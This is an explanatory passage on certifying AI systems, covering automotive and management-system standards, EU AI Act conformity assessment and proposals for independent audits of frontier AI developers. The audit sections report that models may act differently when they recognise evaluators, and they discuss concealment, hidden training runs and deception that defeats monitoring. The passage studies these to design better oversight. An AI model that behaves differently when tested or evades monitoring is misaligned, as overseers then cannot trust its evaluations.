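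ISO/PAS 8800 covers machine learning itself, and SGS's *Introducing ISO/PAS 8800* (2025) describes it as a complement to the two older standards. It applies to AI in the safety-related systems of mass-produced road vehicles other than mopeds. ISO (2024) includes "output insufficiencies" among the causes of harm, so the standard covers a missed pedestrian even if nothing malfunctioned. The braking team would turn "detect pedestrians" into measurable targets, such as the maximum share of people within 50 metres that the model may miss at night. It would also set requirements for the training data, such as including enough examples of wheelchair users, and then argue that a model that meets these targets and requirements is safe enough.

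The document leaves the developer to set the targets. According to ISO, it describes properties that can support "a convincing safety assurance claim", but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks, which most pedestrian detectors use. As a Publicly Available Specification, it needed less agreement than a full international standard, and ISO normally has to convert it to a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

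Outside the car industry, the main guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI. It classifies uses of AI by how directly they affect safety, and AI technologies by how well existing safety standards fit them. A detector that can brake the car by itself is among the most demanding uses. One remedy is to surround the AI with conventional software that engineers can verify, such as a separate radar system that brakes for any large obstacle. This helps when the detector misses an obstacle, but less when it brakes hard on a motorway for a pedestrian who isn't there. The report gives guidance but sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a product to it. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to set requirements.

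### Certificates for AI in cars

Outside bodies certify to ISO/PAS 8800, though the first certificates covered development processes. MUNIK (2025), an automotive safety firm, announced in April 2025 that it had received the first such certificate issued by the German certifier DEKRA. In August, SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025) described Geely as the first carmaker to hold one. Certifiers also sell assessments to ISO 21448. As with ISO 26262, these are voluntary and have no central scheme owner.

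Geely's certificate is some evidence that its engineers have sensible procedures for building a pedestrian detector, covering tasks such as choosing training data and investigating missed detections. It does not give any detector's miss rate, which a buyer would need to find in the safety case for the particular model.

Assessors may also disagree about what counts as suitable. TÜV Rheinland's *ISO/PAS 8800*, a page advertising training, audits and assessments, warns that the requirements "are not always clearly defined". Two certifiers could therefore reach different decisions about the same company.

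Vehicle regulators test behaviour directly. UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking, includes a test in which a child-sized dummy crosses in front of the car. Passing shows that the whole system can stop for one kind of pedestrian in good conditions, but not how the car would respond to somebody pushing a bicycle at night.

### ISO/IEC 42001: certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to any organisation that develops or uses AI. It requires a management system: a policy, people responsible for carrying it out, assessments of risks and of effects on people, internal audits, and a procedure for correcting what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data quality and incident reporting, and a company can leave one out if it justifies the omission. Certificates normally last three years, with an audit each year.

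Several large AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic followed in January 2025. Microsoft has one for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google has one for its cloud business. The scope of a certificate matters as much for these companies as it does for a firewall. Amazon's first certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use other companies' models.

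ISO/IEC 42006 sets the rules for the bodies that issue these certificates. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, mainly by specifying what auditors must know about AI and how long audits should take. BSI, the UK's national standards body (not the German agency with the same initials), published it in July 2025 and warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers (BSI, 2025). It cited a shortage of qualified auditors and said hundreds of British firms sell AI assurance, many of which also develop AI. BSI sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so it benefits if customers avoid unaccredited competitors, but its complaint about those firms' independence is fair.

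BSI also cites its own survey, in which 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not validate a tool. Suppose a certified company releases a chatbot that sometimes recommends a fatal dose of a common painkiller. The table shows what an auditor might conclude at the company's next audit, depending on how the company came to release the chatbot.

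| What happened before the release | Likely result of the audit |
|---|---|
| The company found the problem in testing, and its managers accepted the risk under the company's own criteria | The company conforms, if it can justify the criteria and has records of the decision |
| The company's procedure required a test of medical advice, but the team skipped it to meet a deadline | A nonconformity, which the company must correct to keep its certificate |
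| The company followed its procedure, but nobody thought of painkillers | The company conforms, if it investigates the failure and updates its risk assessment |

The chatbot is equally dangerous in all three cases. The company is most likely to lose its certificate in the second, but even then it could keep it by making sure that teams no longer skip the test. The auditor can report that the company has not dealt with the consequences, but cannot take the chatbot off the market. A small developer with a very safe model but no written procedures would fail the audit.

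The certificate still has some value, because a company that has to record its risks and investigate incidents is more likely to notice the problem and less able to deny knowing about it. A hospital choosing a chatbot would also want test results for the exact version it plans to use.

Schemes that certify how AI behaves are beginning to appear. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, 2026) reports that BSI introduced three schemes in October 2026, including one on the performance of large language models. The hospital would need to know which tasks such a certificate covered, because a good score on summarising letters would be little evidence that the model handles doses correctly. It would also need to know which version BSI tested and what score counted as a pass.

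### Who assesses high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The certificates described so far are voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires conformity assessment, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk, and it lets the provider (usually the developer) assess many of those itself. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which procedure applies to which system. The table summarises the main cases, with the dates now in force.

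| System | Who assesses it | When the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI that is, or helps keep safe, a product for which EU law already requires outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually a notified body, under the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometrics, such as identifying people at a distance or recognising emotions | The provider, if it fully applies harmonised standards or official common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
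| AI used in critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and some other sensitive areas | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in cars | Nobody under the AI Act; the EU may add requirements to vehicle law | No date |

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants falls in the third row. It carries out a first-party assessment, in which it checks its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. The EU has already decided that these systems could do serious harm, so the case for self-assessment depends on how well national authorities enforce the Act afterwards. The Act's preamble justifies self-assessment partly by the limited experience of existing certifiers, and describes it as suitable for an initial phase.

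Outside assessment of a biometric system goes much further. A notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can access the training and test data, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model. Because this is more than a management audit, European accreditation bodies recommend accrediting the assessors to ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. A certificate for such a system lasts at most four years. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset do not count as substantial, even if the system keeps learning.

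For AI inside other products, the AI Act uses the risk classes of existing product law. Jacobs and colleagues argue that these classes fit AI badly because they were designed for other dangers. If the law for a product does not require outside assessment, AI in that product is not high-risk under this route, however much harm it could cause. Their best example is custom-made medical software that informs a diagnosis where an error could kill. Such software belongs to the highest class of medical devices, but custom-made devices are mostly exempt from outside assessment, so the Act's high-risk rules for products do not apply to it.

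They also found that some of the borrowed procedures don't include an audit of the quality management system, which is central to the Act's own procedures. All four authors work for Germany's national accreditation body, which would gain work from more outside assessment, but readers can check the legislation for the gaps they describe.

### Harmonised standards and the postponement

The EU AI Act states its requirements in general terms, for example that a high-risk system must be appropriately accurate and robust. Harmonised standards are meant to turn these into criteria an engineer can check. If a provider follows one, authorities must presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption applies only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, so publication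 by the standards bodies is not enough.

The standards are late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, the bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a second one that August. In October 2025 they decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the consultation on it goes well. Comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version. A provider could therefore get a legal presumption of conformity by following a standard with faults that reviewers had already pointed out.

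The first standard, EN 18286, was ready in July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, dates its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. The others were still in development that month. EN 18286 covers the provider's quality management system, so following it creates no presumption that a system is accurate or secure. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates in saying that the standard "changes everything". A certificate to ISO/IEC 42001 creates no presumption at all, because that is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

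The delay affects who has to assess biometric systems. A provider can assess its own system only if it can apply standards or common specifications for all the relevant requirements, and one standard on quality management does not cover them all. If the remaining standards are not ready by December 2027, and the Commission has not issued common specifications instead, providers of biometric systems will need notified bodies to assess their systems.

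The high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 for sensitive uses and August 2027 for products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to the dates in the table, citing delays in standards and in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment. Lawmakers had few good alternatives, since providers would otherwise have had to prove conformity without agreed tests. But job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the rules to protect them from being rejected by faulty software.

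### How many notified bodies exist

Very few bodies, and possibly none, seem to have been designated under the AI Act. The Commission has to publish an up-to-date list, but there seems to be no reported count from late 2026. *The orphan line item*, a blog post about the situation in March 2026, is weak evidence because it states that the official database contained none and then that there were "very few".

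DEKRA (2026) announced in March that the Dutch accreditation body, RvA, had accredited it for three kinds of biometric AI: remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people into categories. Under the Act, only notified bodies may conduct conformity assessment, as Germany's Bundesnetzagentur explains. DEKRA's announcement describes it as "authorized to conduct conformity assessment" but does not mention notification. Each designation also covers only certain types of system, identified by codes in *Annex XIV*, which the Digital Omnibus added to the Act, so a body designated for biometrics could not use that designation to assess a medical scanner.

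Medical devices may face the worst shortage. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, expects designation for AI might not begin until early 2027, which would leave about a year and a half to designate the bodies and assess the products. Its members want to avoid a second designation procedure, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty. But they also went through a similar change when the EU tightened its medical device rules, and the EU had to extend those deadlines repeatedly.

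None of these procedures applies to a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, unless somebody builds it into a high-risk system. The Act places separate duties on the developers of these models. The European Parliament note reports that by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for them. Developers can follow a code of practice instead, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

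## Which parts of certification carry over to frontier AI

The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, mostly fall outside the certification schemes that exist for AI. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google develop them, and customers largely have to take the developers' word for how safe they are. The case for certifying these models as laboratories certify firewalls rests on five premises:

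1. Somebody can write requirements precise enough for different assessors to reach the same verdict.
2. The product stays the same long enough for the assessment to be useful.
3. Assessors can see what they need.
4. Assessors can afford to fail a client.
5. Someone with power demands the result and reads it.

Certified firewalls do not fully meet all five either, so how much of certification carries over depends on how far frontier models fall short and whether a workable substitute exists.

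*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan. It proposes that outside experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims, and compare the developers' practices with agreed standards. Many of its authors work for organisations that assess AI or might sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. They would benefit from more demand for audits, but they are frank about the obstacles.

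### Whether two assessors would agree

If an assessor fails to get dangerous help from a model, that is weak evidence that nobody else could. Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help an amateur break into a company's network. One competent assessor might ask for help in several hundred ways and get only refusals or useless answers. Another might give the model tools for running code, split the attack into harmless-looking steps and break in.

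Chance also affects the result. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the same input can produce different outputs, so one test is not enough. If the model gives dangerous help once in 1,000 attempts, an assessor who tries 100 times has a 90% chance of missing it. By the same formula as for missed pedestrians, the assessor would need about 3,000 attempts without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000. Even at that rate, a million requests would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers.

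Assessors also disagree about what counts as failure. Brundage and colleagues report that organisations use different threat models and scoring rules, and often don't write down what a model must do to pass. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Common Criteria evaluators can also disagree about an attack, but they share a published table for scoring it.

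Some requirements are already precise enough to assess. An assessor can check whether the developer ran the tests its own policy requires before a release, who approved any exceptions, and who can copy the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Audits of ordinary information security are well established, and some frontier developers undergo them.

Developers could borrow Common Criteria's Security Target for claims about behaviour. The developer would list the tasks the model failed, the tools it had and the number of attempts, rather than just say that the model is safe, and an outsider would check the list. Brundage and colleagues find that many current claims are too vague to check this way. They also suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Two teams with equal access to one model could measure this fairly cheaply, ideally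 before anyone issues certificates.

### Whether the model stays the same

A model's weights do not change after training unless the developer trains it further. The developer can keep a dated version available, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file can show whether it is the version the assessors tested.

But customers use a larger system built around the weights. It includes hidden instructions, filters, search tools, memory and rules for choosing between models, and changing any of these can change how the system behaves. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers have updated models during an evaluation and switched to weaker versions without notice when their servers were overloaded.

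A developer also has many versions of its AI in use at once. Its public chatbot may have good safeguards while one customer has a version with fewer, and its own staff may use a more capable model that nobody outside has seen. An accurate audit of the chatbot could still miss the greatest risk, as the IBM 4758's certification did.

One substitute is to certify how the developer builds, tests and updates its models, as IEC 62443 does for makers of industrial equipment, though a developer with good procedures can still release a dangerous model.

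Brundage and colleagues propose another substitute, in which findings lapse when the facts behind them change. Each finding would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. A finding that a filter blocks requests for help with cyberattacks would lapse the day the developer removed the filter. Auditors would examine slow-changing things such as governance about once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously.

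It is hard to decide which changes should void an audit. Correcting a spelling mistake in the hidden instructions should not, but there is no agreed threshold for larger changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly addresses this with criteria for when a new model is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. A strict rule could recreate the patch dilemma by penalising a developer for fixing a flaw in its filter. To avoid this, findings could remain provisionally valid while the auditor checks an urgent safety fix.

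### What outside assessors can see

At the start of 2026, most outside assessors had only black-box access, so they could send a model questions and read its answers. A few had gray-box access, which adds partial information about how the model works, such as the reasoning it writes before answering. White-box access, which includes the weights and the model's internal activity, was very rare. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors seldom had more than a few weeks and often had only days.

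They estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assessed frontier AI safety full-time. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20, while the UK's AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Philanthropy and the AI developers funded the assessors outside government. Public reports often omitted the assessment methods and sometimes the assessor's name.

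Assessors have still been useful when developers gave them better access. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found problems that developers fixed before release. METR read the unredacted version of an Anthropic risk report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

In December 2025, eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, RAND and SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on common standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, forbids payment that depends on the result, and calls for evaluators to choose their own methods. The forum's members are writing rules for their own work, as certifiers did for IEC 62443, but these rules at least make it harder for a developer to set the terms of its own evaluation.

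Access has since improved at one developer, Anthropic. In September 2026, its chief executive committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which also calls for laws on auditing and embedded evaluators.

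Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics who doubt that evaluators who share an office with a developer's staff can stay impartial. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects them to make friends there and become reluctant to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo nevertheless thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, so keeping them out of the building would not help. Rotating them, as Gujarat did with its pollution auditors, might help them stay impartial.

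Anthropic can also redact evaluators' findings for security, legal or commercial reasons, but not just because they are unfavourable. Even so, Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Evaluators could reduce this risk by stating publicly whether they agree with each redaction, as METR did.

Even full access may not show an assessor how a model normally behaves. Krywko reports that in August 2026 Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work for an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the user. A model may learn to recognise an assessor without anyone intending it, unlike the diesel cars that Volkswagen deliberately programmed to recognise emissions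 tests.

Chiodo suggests sampling what models do when they do not seem to be under test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that this would not reveal new problems before they happen. Assessors probably need both deliberate tests to look for rare dangers and samples of real use to check whether the tests were realistic.

### The AI Assurance Levels

Access varies widely between audits, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how far readers can rely on a given audit. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated the costs in the table.

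| Level | Time and cost | Access needed | What it can largely rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring failures of safeguards | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment |
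| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Gray-box access, detailed safety documents, records of computing use, staff interviews | Negligence and selective reporting of test results in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere in the company; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
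| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help an amateur break into a network. At AAL-1, the auditor might report finding no sign of this ability in three weeks of testing. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the developer's tests and check that customers are using the model that was tested. At AAL-3, the auditor would know whether the developer was using a more capable model internally, provided the monitoring worked. An AAL-4 audit should catch a developer determined to hide such a model.

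The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. It lists METR's review of Anthropic's risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, and estimated that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026. Its dates for the top two levels are early and late 2027, but these are uncertain and assume large investments. Anthropic's embedded evaluators may have some of the access that AAL-3 requires, but AAL-3 also requires that someone other than the developer pay them.

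One obstacle to the highest levels of certification is that an auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, but an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Accounting for all the computing a company does is a partial solution. If its chips could have done 100 units of work in a month and the auditor can explain 97, any hidden training run on those chips used at most 3 units that month. This works only if the auditor can trust the records of what the chips did.

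Changes can also take effect almost instantly. A developer could switch off a safety filter an hour after an inspection, so auditors need reliable automatic monitoring between visits.

The third problem is secrecy, since the information auditors need most is often what a developer most needs to protect from thieves and competitors. Arms inspectors face the same difficulty. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model, but they are still too slow for frontier systems. Anthropic and AISI have tried using secure hardware to hide the model from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AI models that write proofs about software could speed up work on the monitoring tools, though a proof about a tool would not show that the developer had connected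 every computer to it.

The AALs resemble the EALs of Common Criteria, with some important differences.

| | EAL | AAL |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | One version of one product | One system at AAL-1, and more of the company at each higher level |
| What a higher level mainly adds | More design evidence and testing | Less reliance on what the company says |
| What the top level requires | Mathematical proof about the design | Records and hardware that the company cannot secretly alter |
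| What happens after a change | The certificate still applies only to the old version | The finding lapses or drops to a lower level |
| How settled the rules are | An international standard with a detailed manual | A proposal in outline |

Neither scale measures how safe a product is. An auditor could conclude with great confidence at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Buyers who mistake EAL6 for a high security score would probably misread AAL-3 the same way, especially if developers advertised it.

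Frontier models have no equivalent of a Protection Profile, so two developers could both pass at AAL-2 after making very different claims. An agreed minimum set of claims would make the levels much more useful.

### Whether an assessor can afford to fail a developer

An auditor of frontier AI has only a handful of possible clients, whereas a laboratory that tests firewalls can look for another vendor if it loses one. In other fields, a firm that earns more than 10% or 15% of its fees from one client may be considered too dependent on it. An auditor needs at least 11 clients to keep each below 10% of its fees, and at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI may need a higher threshold. Auditors could also take other work, as accounting firms do.

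The developer also controls access to the model. A laboratory can buy a firewall even if the vendor stops cooperating, but it can't buy an unreleased model. Even an assessor that charges no fee might therefore lose the chance to test the next model if it publishes a harsh finding. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, describes third-party assessment as something its members arrange "where appropriate" to confirm or supplement their internal work, which leaves the decision to the company being assessed.

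Some assessors can be blunt because they don't depend on developers to survive. In a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of the safety group Redwood Research writes that the group would not want to lose its official relationships with developers but could survive without them. Government institutes have public funding. Individual experts may be less free to be blunt, because many own shares in frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

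Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, since philanthropic funding is too small and unpredictable. A pooled fund would make an assessor's next fee depend less on a favourable finding, but a developer could still refuse to let a strict assessor in unless a law or a binding contract prevented it.

### Who demands an audit

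Illinois has passed the first law in the United States requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, 2026). Each must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires independent audits.

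The Illinois law requires the developer to give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. According to a summary by the software reseller Carahsoft, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer. The summary also says that the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer still hires the auditor, so the law does not remove the conflict of interest.

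Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says it covers the developer's obligations under the Act and its internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the law as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which developers explain how they manage catastrophic risks. On the narrower reading, a developer with a modest framework could pass more easily than one with an ambitious framework, much as a vendor can certify a firewall against a short list of claims. The auditor could still expose a company that breaks its own promises, a safeguard that people in California and New York can't count on.

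In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models. Signing is voluntary, and at the start of 2026 Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. The requirement also depends on whether signatories can find qualified evaluators, and few people do this work.

The US Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that one discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. These evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, and the developer could not dismiss them for an unwelcome finding.

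Demand could also come from buyers and insurers. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI for uses such as health and defence. The number of evaluated products rose quickly after the US rule on Common Criteria took effect, which suggests this could work. But some developers have no customers who could insist on an audit, and some insurers are excluding harm from AI instead of asking for the evidence they would need to price it.

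A legal duty to publish an audit doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it. The NSA warned agencies about Ivanti's VPN product while the product was still on the NSA's own list of recommended products. An audit of a frontier developer would have more effect if a named official had to respond to it in writing and could delay a release or order a correction.

### Who may audit, and who accredits the auditors

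Under the Illinois law, an auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier AI, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. But there are no generally accepted criteria for auditing frontier models, and the law does not seem to name a body that accredits auditors. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), a column in the Chicago Tribune, complains that the law describes a profession that does not exist. Developers may therefore be the first to judge whether the auditors they hire are competent.

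Existing accreditation does not ensure that an auditor can test frontier models. A firm accredited to certify AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 knows how to check a company's procedures, but it may have nobody who can test whether a model can break into a network. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, and there are not enough such people. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire specialists and that university researchers be trained to join audits.

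The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. Governments have begun to offer guidance. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the United States and Japan, published its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, which concerns third-party evaluators. Such guidance could become the basis for accreditation, but a developer cannot yet use it to look up a competent auditor.

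Brundage and colleagues propose two institutions. The first is an accreditation programme that would offer individual auditors a basic qualification and further ones in subjects such as biosecurity and information security. It could also accredit organisations. The second is an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit that Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed. The new body would inspect audits, fine poor auditors and revoke their accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards.

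This would be stricter than the system for product certifiers, in which accreditation bodies mostly evaluate one another. One suggested inspection method is for a second team to repeat an audit with the same access, which resembles the back-checks in Gujarat. The overseer would need board members from outside the AI and auditing industries, and a budget that does not depend on the goodwill of the firms it supervises.

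### Private auditors, government evaluators or no certificates yet

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public oversight. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that private firms can adapt faster to new models. Using private auditors would also prevent one government body from controlling all scrutiny of AI. The history of Common Criteria supports their argument about capacity, because commercial laboratories ended the long waits for the NSA's engineers. It is less encouraging about oversight, since in 2012 Murdoch and colleagues still knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence.

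Direct government evaluation has the advantage that the developer neither chooses nor pays the evaluator. A government can also compel access by law, and it knows things about weapons and foreign hackers that it cannot share with a private firm. AISI shows that a government can recruit technical staff in useful numbers. But a government that depends on a company's models, or wants its national industry to win, may hesitate to publish bad news, as Britain did over the tachographs. A government could also use its access to punish a company it dislikes.

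The two approaches can be combined. The European think tank interface wants public money for a market in private assessment, as well as stronger government institutes. A sensible division would give governments the tests that need secret knowledge, such as those for biological weapons. Private auditors could check security, governance and less sensitive behaviour, and government teams could repeat a random sample of the auditors' checks.

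There is also a good argument against issuing any certificates for now. The CDEI's study of older fields found that certification tended to come after agreed standards and working methods, and frontier AI lacks both. A hospital or bank could trust a certified model more than the evidence justifies. A developer could also use the certificate to defend itself in court after an accident the auditor could not realistically have foreseen.

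Waiting has a downside too, because without outside assessment the public has to rely on what developers say about themselves. But the danger of false assurance comes mainly from the certificate, and assessors can examine a model without issuing one. Like ISASecure's plant inspectors, they could give no overall pass or fail and instead publish what access they had, what they tried, what they found and which changes would void the findings. The first certificates could cover narrower matters on which assessors already tend to agree, such as how well a developer protects its model weights from theft.
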